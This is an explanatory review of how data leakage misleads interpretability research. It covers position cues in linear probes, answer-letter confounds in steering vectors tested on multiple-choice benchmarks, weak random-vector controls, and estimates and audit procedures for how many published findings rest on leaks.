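Even when the training and test sets share no text, a token's position can predict the label in both. This matters for *How Much is Left?* (2026), in which Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model has yet to write. If a response has $T$ tokens, the target at token $t$ is $T - t$, which falls by one with every token. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets.

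They compared the probe with a constant guess and with a countdown, which estimates the total length from the end of the prompt and then subtracts one per token. Other controls used shuffled labels or surface features of the prompt, but no baseline used token position alone. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, the average error was 70 tokens for the constant, 44 for the countdown and 37 for the probe. Across the models and datasets, the probe beat the constant in all 20 cases and beat the countdown by more than one token in 13.

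The countdown does not make full use of position. Suppose responses are equally likely to have 100, 200 or 300 tokens, and the prompt doesn't indicate which. The countdown starts at 200, reaches zero at token 200 and stays there. But a response that is still going at token 250 must have 300 tokens, so 50 remain. A rule that uses only the current position and the three possible lengths has an average error of 50 tokens, compared with 58 for the countdown and 67 for the best constant. A probe could therefore beat the countdown by tracking position, without detecting anything about how this particular response will end.

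One of their results is hard to explain by position. At the word "Wait", where a model often starts to correct itself, the probe's estimate for Qwen3-4B rose by 73 tokens on average, while at other words in similar positions it fell by 0.7. Merzouk and colleagues note that the probe may simply have learned that "Wait" tends to come before much more text.

The two synthetic datasets also leak between training and test sets. Their prompts ask the model to count up to a number, or down from it, and both sets contain one example for each number from 0 to 300. Every test prompt is therefore also in the training set, and so is its last-token activation. The probe's error of 5 tokens when Llama counts down doesn't show that it would work for a number that was not in the training set. The other five datasets don't have this problem because their training and test prompts are separate.

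### Counting the items in a list

The choice of split can also determine whether a probe appears to have found a general quantity. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked models how many items were in lists of 3 to 15 common words. They trained a linear probe to predict the true number from the activation where the model is about to answer. With an ordinary random split, the probe for Qwen 2.5-32B was 92% accurate after rounding, while the model's own answers were 70% accurate. On 11-item lists, these figures were 85% and 5%.

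Ait Hou and colleagues also tested the probe on two stricter splits. In the first, they left all lists of one length, such as 12, out of the training set but kept shorter and longer ones. The probe was still right more than 70% of the time for lengths from 11 to 14. In the second, they trained it only on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. Its accuracy was 0.00, and it predicted about 9.9 for all the longer lists.

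If length 12 is missing from the training set, the probe can interpolate between 11 and 13, much as it can interpolate between the neighbours of a missing sentence. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore conclude that the count is readable within the trained range, but not that the model has a single direction for number that continues indefinitely.

Position could also explain this result. In the examples they give, each common word is one token, so the position of the closing bracket determines the count exactly. Their controls don't include predicting the count from position alone. The failure on longer lists doesn't rule position out, because a model's activations don't have to change linearly with position. Lists of random strings would help separate count from position, since 11 strings took 49 tokens in one example.

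### How to make grouped and contiguous splits

A grouped split keeps all examples from one passage, document or prompt on the same side. A contiguous split holds out an unbroken stretch of a recording or text. The steps are similar:

1. Decide what will be new when the probe is in use, such as new articles or longer lists. The test set should be new in the same way.
2. Give every example a group number. Put paraphrases, translations and near-copies in the same group as the original. If A overlaps with B, and B with C, all three belong together.
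3. Assign whole groups to training or test before breaking the texts into tokens. For one long recording, hold out a block and discard some data on either side of it, enough for the similarity between neighbouring recordings to fade.
4. Choose the layer and the penalty on large weights by splitting the training groups again, also by group.
5. Check that no group number appears on both sides. Then train one baseline on closeness or group identity, which should do no better than guessing, and another on position and length.
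6. Estimate the uncertainty from the number of groups as well as the number of tokens.

Hadidi and colleagues did this for a Pereira experiment with 96 passages, four on each of 24 topics. In each of eight rounds, they took one passage from each topic and used half of these, 12 passages, as the test set. They split the remaining passages the same way to choose the penalty. These steps don't remove cues shared by a whole source, and doing that requires holding out sources, as Fomin did.

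The last step can change the conclusion even when the split is sound. If each test document has $k$ tokens, and the probe's errors within a document have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ test tokens are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty test articles of 200 tokens give 4,000 tokens, but with $\rho = 0.5$ they are worth about 40. For a probe with 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 6.3 percentage points instead of 0.6.

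## Steering vectors that follow the answer letter

Leaks can also mislead researchers about what a steering vector does. Many researchers build and test these vectors on multiple-choice questions, where each answer has a meaning and a letter. If one letter is correlated with the wanted behaviour, the vector may push the model towards that letter, and this will look like success on a test in the same format.

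### How the letter gets into the vector

Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences in activations between paired prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used it to build vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. One of their questions asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. They appended "A" to the question in one prompt and "B" in the other, then subtracted the activation at one letter from the activation at the other.

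They argued that this isolates the behaviour and cancels other variables, because the rest of the prompt stays the same. It does cancel the topic and wording of the question, but the letter differs in every pair. Suppose that replacing "B" with "A" shifts the activation by $u$, and replacing the unwanted answer with the wanted one shifts it by $b$. If the wanted answer is A in a share $p$ of the questions, the vector is

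$$v = b + (2p - 1)\,u$$

The letter cancels when $p$ is one half. Otherwise there is a dataset leak: the vector contains $0.4u$ when $p = 0.7$, and all of $u$ when the wanted answer is always A. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that the activations always separated by letter. They expected activations from good datasets to separate by behaviour too, and found that they did from about a third of the way through the model.

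### Balancing the letters

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, balanced the letters in 40 datasets so that the wanted answer was A as often as B. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", they balanced those too. They varied the steering strength $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the logit of the wanted letter rose relative to that of the other letter. This slope varied greatly between questions. In several datasets it was negative for almost half of the questions, which means the vector pushed the model away from the wanted answer on those questions.

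The answer letter still affected steering despite the balancing. Steering worked better when the wanted answer was B on questions about accepting a new, neutral goal, and when it was A on questions about whether the model knows it is a text-only system. In some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in its effect between questions, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

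Tan and colleagues did not establish why the bias survived. The letter's effect on the activations may differ from question to question, in which case it wouldn't cancel completely. An average over a balanced test set can hide the bias. Suppose the vector raises the wanted answer by $m$ because of its meaning, and also raises A relative to B by $k$. The slope is then $m + k$ when the wanted answer is A and $m - k$ when it is B. With $m = 1$ and $k = 2$, the average slope is 1, but the individual slopes are 3 and −1, so the vector steers away from the wanted answer on half the questions.

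### Reassigning the letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a vector follows letters or meanings. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. Each pair of prompts described the same behaviour in two such contexts. Both prompts listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and ended with "Answer:".

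The activations were read at the end of the prompt, when a model that judges both cases correctly is about to write "C" for the chef and "A" for the engineer. The difference between the two activations can therefore represent a preference for C over A as well as for "expected" over "taboo".

Gao and colleagues built vectors for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at a layer three quarters of the way through each. They then fixed the vectors and tested them on new questions with the letters reassigned. Let $\Delta s(o)$ be the change that steering causes in the log-probability of letter $o$. For a vector meant to move the model from label $y^-$ to label $y^+$, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the letter for label $y$ when they built the vector, and $\pi(y)$ its letter in the test. The two competing effects are

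$$E_{\text{letter}} = \Delta s(\pi_0(y^+)) - \Delta s(\pi_0(y^-)), \qquad E_{\text{meaning}} = \Delta s(\pi(y^+)) - \Delta s(\pi(y^-))$$

Take a vector from "taboo" to "expected", and a test in which A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. A vector that follows letters should still raise C relative to A, while one that follows meaning should now raise A relative to B. The table gives the averages over the four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length:

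| A, B and C stand for | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The first row can't distinguish the two explanations, because the letters and meanings coincide. In the second row, steering multiplied the odds of the original target letter against the original source letter by about 20 ($e^{3.00}$) and slightly lowered the odds of the intended meaning.

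The −0.33 doesn't mean that the vector contained nothing about meaning. Suppose a vector follows letters alone, raising C by 1.5 and lowering A by 1.5. In the second row's test, A means expected and B means taboo, so "expected" falls by 1.5 relative to "taboo". A pure letter vector should therefore have a meaning effect of −1.5 there. If the real vector has a letter part $L$ and a meaning part $M$, and each raises one option as much as it lowers another, then

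$$L - \tfrac{1}{2}M = 3.00, \qquad M - \tfrac{1}{2}L = -0.33$$

which gives $L = 3.78$ and $M = 1.56$. The same calculation for the third row gives 3.45 and 0.75. The averages, about 3.6 and 1.2, add up to 4.8, close to the 4.63 measured with the original letters. By this rough estimate, three quarters of the original steering effect came from the letters.

### Letters or rows

In all six of these tests, C was in the third and last row of the list, so the vector might have favoured that row instead of the letter. To separate the effects of row and letter, Gao and colleagues combined six assignments of labels, six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) into 108 conditions. They counted Z and 3 as equivalent to C because each comes third in its set.

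In one condition, X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the rows appear in the order Z, X, Y. A vector from taboo to expected raises X over Y if it follows the meaning, Z over X if it follows the letter, and Y over Z if it follows the row. Across all conditions, an effect of one kind should average to zero in the measures of the other two.

| Model | Meaning effect | Letter effect | Row effect |
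|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The answer letter had a larger effect than the row in every model, and a larger effect than the meaning in every model except Qwen. Most of the letter effect was specific to A, B and C. In Mistral, the effect was 4.68 with those letters, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers.

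The models may not have understood the new assignments, in which case no vector could follow the meaning. They did find the task hard, averaging 47% to 51% accuracy before steering, compared with 33% for guessing. Gao and colleagues therefore asked the models directly which symbol stood for each label, and left out the 10 of 72 combinations of model, assignment and symbols that failed this check. They also repeated the analysis on pairs that a model had judged correctly under all six A/B/C assignments, and the letter effect still exceeded the meaning effect, by 0.43 on average.

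### Where the letter effect arises

Gao and colleagues built vectors at four depths, gave them the same length and measured their effects on the probabilities of the options:

| Depth in the model | Letter effect | Letter effect minus meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Halfway through the models, the vectors followed meaning slightly more than letters. In older work, Panickssery et al. and Tan et al. both steered the smaller Llama 2 model at layer 13 of 32, earlier than any layer in the table. The letter effect may be weaker there, although Tan et al.'s results show that it was still present.

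The letter effect also depends on which token the activation is read from. When Gao and colleagues read it at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004, because the causal mask keeps later text from influencing earlier activations. Reading earlier doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, and the resulting vector did almost nothing.

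They then looked for the part of the vector responsible for the letter effect. For letters $a$ and $b$ with logits $z(a)$ and $z(b)$, they computed the gradient

$$g = \nabla_h\,[\,z(a) - z(b)\,], \qquad \text{change in } z(a) - z(b) \;\approx\; \alpha\, g \cdot v$$

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation most strongly favours $a$ over $b$. Between 4 and 16 directions per model captured over 90% of these gradients. Gao and colleagues split each steering vector into a component within those directions and a remainder at right angles to them. The component had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0% of the effect.

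Much of that contrast follows from the method, because the remainder is at right angles to nearly all of $g$ and the formula therefore predicts that it will barely affect the letters. The 15.4% is more informative, because these models' activations have thousands of dimensions and a random vector would have less than 0.5% of its squared length in so few of them. The remainder wasn't a cleaner concept vector, since its meaning effect was only 0.006.

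Gao and colleagues also built a vector from the gradients alone, without comparing taboo scenarios with expected ones. At the same length, its letter effect was 0.417, almost twice that of the real steering vector. A vector can therefore get an excellent score in the original format without representing social norms.

### Results that favour meaning

The pattern is common but not universal. Gao and colleagues repeated the NormBank test with a method that edits selected attention heads, and the letter effect was again larger in the three models where that method worked. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was larger on average under all five reassignments. But in Qwen the meaning effect was larger under all five, by an average of 1.97, while in Gemma the letter effect was larger by 3.09. Qwen was often the most accurate model on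 this task before steering, which may partly explain its result. Accuracy can't be the full explanation, because Gemma was also right about two thirds of the time.

On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average effect favoured meaning under all five reassignments. Differences in the experimental setup, rather than the dataset, may explain this. For three of the four models, Gao and colleagues used an earlier layer than on NormBank, and NormBank vectors from halfway through the models also favoured meaning. They also used a different steering strength, and the paired actions did not share a context. Testing Social Chemistry 101 at the later layers used for NormBank would show how much the layer matters.

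### Re-encoding the answers as a check

Gao and colleagues' test needs no new data, and other researchers can apply it to an existing vector:

1. Fix the vector, layer and strength before looking at any reassigned questions.
2. Write each test question with every assignment of letters to answers, and vary the row order separately. Include a version with other symbols and one in which the model answers in words.
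3. Check that the unsteered model understands each assignment.
4. Compute the letter and meaning effects for each question, and report the results separately for each letter.

With two options, swapping the letters is enough to separate the effects. If steering raises the log-odds of the wanted answer by $e_0$ originally and by $e_1$ after the swap, then

$$m = \frac{e_0 + e_1}{2}, \qquad k = \frac{e_0 - e_1}{2}$$

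where $m$ is the part that follows the meaning and $k$ the part that follows the letter. If the answers also trade rows, $k$ includes any effect of the row.

The same idea can improve the vector. Gao and colleagues built one vector for each of the six assignments, averaged them and rescaled the result to the original length. On average across the 108 conditions, the new vector favoured meaning in every model except Mistral, where it still slightly favoured letters. With the original letters, its effect was only 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the old vector, so a test in that format alone would have made the old vector look better. But when the models had to answer in words, the new vector had the larger effect, 3.91 compared with 2.85.

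### Free-form answers

People usually want to steer what a model writes, not which option it picks. Gao and colleagues therefore tested three of Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors on open-ended questions, using the two Llama 2 chat models. Three language models rated 918 responses from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and their median ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180. The multiple-choice column gives the change in log-odds, so only the signs are comparable between the columns:

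| Vector | Model | Multiple choice | Free-form rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |

Only the free-form changes for hallucination in the 13B model and sycophancy in the 7B model are clearly different from zero. The refusal vector strongly affected which option the models picked but not how often they refused. In the 7B model, the sycophancy vector clearly changed free-form answers but did not strongly affect which option the model picked, so a multiple-choice test would have missed its effect.

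The original paper contains a similar result. In the 7B model, switching from subtracting the refusal vector to adding it raised the probability of the refusing option from 0.42 to 0.89. GPT-4's average rating of the free-form responses went from 4.60 to 4.62.

Answer letters don't explain this failure. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94% to 110% of their multiple-choice effect, so on average they followed the meaning of the options. Individual questions could still have a letter bias of the kind Tan and colleagues found. A vector can apparently make a model prefer an option that describes refusing without making it refuse.

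Published results based on multiple-choice scores are therefore open to two doubts. The vector may not follow the meaning of the answers, and an effect on the chosen answer may not carry over to behaviour. Tan and colleagues used these scores because free-form steering is hard to measure objectively and earlier work had found that multiple-choice and free-form results usually agree. They give strong evidence that steering is unreliable on multiple-choice questions, but some behaviours that seemed impossible to steer might respond better in free text.

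### Why successful steering does not rule out a leak

As with the earlier vector built from "not" sentences, steering can succeed because of a leaked cue. If a vector contains the intended behaviour $b$ and some amount $c$ of an incidental cue $u$, its effect on the score is roughly

$$\alpha\, g \cdot v = \alpha\,(g \cdot b + c\, g \cdot u)$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of whatever score the researcher uses. The second term could supply all of a positive result.

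Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, studied a less obvious cue, the probability the model already gives each possible answer. A competent model usually gives correct answers more probability than wrong ones, so a vector from wrong to correct answers may push the model towards whichever answer it already gives more probability. Yu and colleagues tested this using questions where the model gave a wrong answer more probability than the correct one. In a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, a single vector built to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

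In a related experiment, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model assigned the higher probability. The probes could still identify correct answers to new questions. The steering result comes from one small model and two datasets, so it may not hold widely. But it illustrates how a vector can reliably improve a model's answers on an ordinary benchmark and still do harm on the questions where the model needs correcting.

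Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt for each of 36 datasets. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so good performance doesn't identify one direction as the model's representation of a behaviour.

### What random directions control for

The usual control is to steer with random vectors of the same length. If they have much less effect, the result isn't due only to the size of the disturbance to the model's activations. But this control is weak. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random vector's cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.014 for a model with 5,120-dimensional activations, so it contains almost none of either the intended concept or the leaked cue. A vector that outperforms random ones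 could therefore still work because of the cue. Sahoo and colleagues' vector did not outperform them, but Gao and colleagues had subtracted the effects of random vectors from the NormBank results, and the letter effect was still 3.00.

Vectors of equal length can also disturb the model's output by very different amounts. When Gao and colleagues rescaled the two parts of their steering vector to the same length, the part that affected letters changed the answer probabilities over 90 times as much as the other, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. So a random vector may look ineffective because it points in a direction that hardly affects the output.

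Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, dealt with this by adjusting each vector's strength until it caused the same change in next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts. They tested a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, whose average effect was 4.23, and compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

| Control vectors | Effect exceeded by 5% of them | Number that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 with it |
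|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the activations' eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Same pairs, with the sign of each difference chosen at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The last control, which looks the most demanding because it uses the same activations and recipe, produced many vectors close to the real one. The four that outperformed the real vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. This can happen when the differences between pairs mostly lie along one line, since random signs then often produce a vector along that line. A near-copy outperforming the real vector is poor evidence that the real vector is unspecific, so Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines along with the test.

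*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports better results for Contrastive Activation Addition. Its average effect was 0.124, compared with nearly zero for random vectors of equal length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors matched for their effect on unrelated prompts. The near-zero average for shuffled labels doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues, because some shuffled-label vectors point the same way as the real one and others point the opposite way, so their effects cancel out in the average. The paper concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but it doesn't conclude that this direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

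None of these controls can detect a leaked letter. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to both the behaviour and the letters, so even a vector that consisted entirely of $u$ would easily beat the shuffled ones. A more useful comparison is a vector built from the suspected cue alone, like the one Gao and colleagues made from the letter gradients. For a truthfulness vector that might depend on negation, a researcher could build the comparison vector from pairs of true statements, one with "not" and one without. If it steers the model about as well as the original on the usual test, that test can't distinguish truth from negation.

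## How many published findings may rest on leaks

The cases so far show how leaks can produce false findings, but not how many published findings are false for this reason. There are three quantities to estimate: the share of studies exposed to a leak, the share whose numbers would change without it, and the share whose conclusions would change. The second can't be larger than the first, or the third larger than the second, but they can be far apart:

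| Case | Source of the leak | Effect on the numbers | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues' error probes | Different methods located most correct and most wrong answers | Unknown | Probably none |
| GPT2-XL and the Pereira brain recordings | Random split | Score fell but stayed above zero | The model still predicts the recordings, but the link between brain scores and next-word prediction largely disappeared |
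| GPT2-XL and the Blank brain recordings | Random split | Score fell to chance | No evidence of prediction on this dataset |
| Gao and colleagues' NormBank vectors | Fixed answer letters | Meaning effect fell from 4.63 to between −0.97 and 2.18 | The vectors mostly followed the letters |

In the Pereira case, one conclusion survived and another didn't, so the third share also depends on which conclusion an auditor tests. A small change in the numbers can be harmless, as when a formatting bug moved a result from 0.400 to 0.395, but a change that small could overturn a claim about a small difference.

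Many published findings are probably exposed to dataset leaks, since the audit of 14 benchmarks found strong surface cues in several widely used ones. Exposure alone doesn't determine the other two shares, because some classifiers trained on such data relied heavily on the cues and others barely used them.

### What surveys and replications have counted

No one seems to have counted the leaks in probing or steering research, and existing surveys cover other things, so any overall rate would be a guess.

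The largest review is *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models, all from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model. The questions covered what each paper claims, and the researchers deliberately didn't ask the language model to judge whether the methods were sound. The main results don't count baselines, data splits or padding errors. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 13 said they relied on sanity checks, and 8 said they either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Most respondents had used methods that score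 the importance of each input, so their answers may not apply to people who train probes.

Two other surveys compare the strength of papers' claims with their methods. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined 10 papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Two people then checked the titles and abstracts of 30 papers for such a section and also found none. Lin and Liu chose the 10 papers by hand and say their results are not estimates of prevalence.

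Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, had language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supports, or 47.0% under a more lenient reading of conventional phrases. An example is saying that a model "encodes" a property after only training a probe. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. It is also little evidence of how common leaks are, because a claim can be overstated or cautious whether or not the cache behind it is faulty.

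Replication projects come closer, because they run the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to check 30 interpretability projects, 10 written by people and 20 by AI agents. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, mostly because of execution errors such as missing packages and arrays of the wrong shape. The standard was strict, since a project had to pass a check in all three runs. One human-written project had published probe results without the code that trained the probes, so nobody could use its repository to check them for leaks.

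*ReproBridge* (2026), which covers machine learning in general, reports reruns of 1,463 results from 36 papers. Of these reruns, 70.3% gave numbers compatible with the published ones. But a successful rerun doesn't rule out a leak. If the original code omits the attention mask or splits the data at random, the rerun repeats the error and returns the same inflated score.

Writing new code could avoid such errors. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems reproduce 16 interpretability papers from their claims alone. Human experts and a language model scored how reliably the systems carried out the experiments, but did not assess whether the original results contained leaks. Reproducing a result with new code could expose a mistake in one team's script, but not a cue in a dataset or a fault in a library that both teams use.

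There also seem to be no published corrections that attribute a false interpretability finding to padding or masking. The closest figure to a rate comes from Hadidi and colleagues, who found that one of 28 brain-recording studies outside the datasets they reanalysed used a random split. That figure covers only one kind of leak in one small field.

### Leakage in other sciences

Researchers have documented leakage much more thoroughly in other fields. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews of research that uses a model's predictive performance as evidence for a scientific claim, which is also how most probing studies work. They counted 294 papers with leakage in 17 fields. In Kapoor and Narayanan's latest count, from May 2024, the total is 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews. Some of the reviews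 found:

| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imaging | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| Law | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology (2021 review) | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Neuroimaging (2021 review) | 122 | 18 | 15% |

Twenty of the 41 reviews report both how many papers they checked and how many had errors. Together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. This doesn't estimate how often a typical study has a leak, because the list includes a review only if it found leakage, so it omits fields where reviewers looked and found none. At the extreme, seven entries each list a single affected paper.

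This selection can distort the rate a lot. Suppose that 5% of papers in every field have a leak, and that each review covers five papers. Only 23% of the reviews would find any leaks. If those were the only ones on the list, the apparent rate would be

$$\frac{0.05}{1 - 0.95^5} \approx 22\%$$

Larger reviews reduce this bias, but people may also choose to review fields that they already suspect.

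The total of 648 is probably too low, though a rate calculated from the same list could be too high. Most of the reviews examined the papers' text but not their code, so they would miss many errors. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total a likely "vast underestimate" and notes that most of the fields are medical, probably because medical researchers put more effort into checking earlier work. Language-model interpretability isn't on the list, which may only mean that nobody has reviewed it this way.

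The kinds of error differ too. Many entries involve a missing test set, duplicates in the training and test sets, or features selected using test data. These errors have close equivalents in probing, but the list has little on padding, position numbers or causal masks.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined how often leaks changed conclusions in research on predicting civil wars. They found 124 papers, of which 12 focused on prediction, used separate training and test data, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 had leaks, and these were the only ones that claimed complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression. With the leaks fixed, the complex models did no better in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

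Here all three shares were 4 out of 12. The leaks were concentrated in the papers with the most striking claims, so an audit of famous or surprising results could find a much higher rate than an audit of typical ones. None of the errors was visible in the text of the papers, so a survey based only on reading the papers would have found no leaks.

### A large re-test of steering methods

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) re-tested three steering methods on many more models than the handful used in earlier studies.

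The first method, DoLa, compares next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on 10 models. With the best settings they found for each model, DoLa improved accuracy at picking the correct TruthfulQA answer in two, reduced it in three and left it unchanged in five.

The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt contains several words with their antonyms, a model can usually give the antonym of a new word. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and researchers add it to the activations on a prompt without examples. A task vector is the activation from one layer on a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation on the new prompt. Da Silva and colleagues tested these methods on up to 36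 models and 11 tasks, such as naming capitals and translating words. The table shows how often steering recovered a given share of the accuracy that the same model achieved with five examples:

| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

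With 90% as the standard for success, function vectors failed in 80% of the combinations of model and task with default settings, and in 48% with the best settings. Task vectors failed in 65%. These rates are, if anything, too low, because the researchers took the best result from all the layers they tried.

This is strong evidence that the methods don't work reliably across models, but it doesn't show that leaks produced the original results, because a finding can be correct for one model without holding for others. With DoLa, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers often rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing that layer with earlier ones gave little information about which answer was right. With function vectors, some tasks needed far more attention heads than the method is designed to use. In one example, Mistral's accuracy kept improving until the vector included half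 of the model's heads.

Da Silva and colleagues also considered differences in architecture and training, but couldn't establish what caused the variation. Braun found that steering success correlates with the geometry of the activations used to build the vector, and Luo and colleagues cite research in which changing only the source of the activations changed whether steering worked. Leaks may also contribute in some cases, as *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) points to the biases that Tan and colleagues found.

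A result that rests on a leak can replicate very well. A vector that follows the answer letter may do so in many models, so testing more models on the same questions would make the false finding seem better supported.

*Steering off Course* also contains a correction that a search for formal errata would miss. The original DoLa study added up scores without first converting them to probabilities, which can favour or penalise longer answers. On one TruthfulQA measure, the smallest Llama model scored 0.41 without DoLa and a published 0.64 with it. Da Silva and colleagues fixed the calculation and got 0.52, which reduced the gain from 0.23 to 0.11 but left it substantial. This was a scoring error rather than a leak, but it is another case where the numbers changed much more than the conclusion.

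### What would bias a count

An audit that recomputes caches needs code, and many papers don't provide it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reproduces the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which asks for a reasonable way to reproduce the results but doesn't require authors to release code. If a share $c$ of papers have usable code, and a share $r$ of those have a leak, then the rate among all papers can be anywhere in the range

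$$cr \;\le\; \text{overall rate} \;\le\; cr + (1 - c)$$

With $c = 40\%$ and $r = 5\%$, the range is 2% to 62%. The true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the audit alone can't rule them out. Researchers who share code may be more careful than others, in which case leaks would be less common in the audited papers than in the rest.

Unreported null results push the rate among published papers upwards. Suppose 10% of all probing experiments have a leak that inflates the score. If 90% of these experiments appear to succeed, compared with 30% of the others, and researchers publish only the successes, then the share of published results with a leak is

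$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 25\%$$

Researchers are also more likely to notice errors that lower a score. The deception probes' reversed rankings looked strange enough to prompt an investigation, but an AUROC of 0.85 might not have. The errors that remain in published work therefore probably raise scores more often than they lower them.

Finally, papers are not independent, because one faulty script or dataset can affect dozens of them. An audit might find 20 affected papers that share one mistake, so it should report both the number of affected papers and the number of separate faults.

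### A workable audit

A useful audit could start with one kind of study, such as papers from a given year's main conferences that train probes on cached activations. The steps would be:

1. List all the papers that qualify, and record how many have usable code and data.
2. Draw a random sample from those that do, without favouring well-known papers.
3. Write down each paper's main claim, the number that supports it, and how much that number would have to change to undermine the claim. Doing this in advance prevents the auditors from adjusting the standard to fit the result.
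4. Run the original code and check that it gives the published number.
5. Recompute the cache from each text alone, without padding, and compare the vectors with the original ones.
6. Train the probe again on the new vectors with the original settings.
7. Check how the researchers chose tokens, built the dataset and split it, and repeat the analysis with any faults corrected.
8. Report the three shares separately: papers with a leak, papers whose number changed, and papers whose claim no longer holds.

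The auditors should also test how well they detect leaks. Someone else could plant known leaks in a few clean projects, much as Kim and colleagues did with models, and count how many the auditors find.

*ReproBridge* drew 50 papers at random from those that seemed to have code, and had to exclude 14 because of missing materials, computing requirements or closed models. At that rate, an audit would need to draw about 84 papers to finish with 60. The work is feasible. Bai and colleagues report that human evaluators often spent more than 3.35 hours on a human-written repository, while their AI agents took about an hour. At the human pace, 60 papers would take at least 200 hours, and probably longer with the recomputation.

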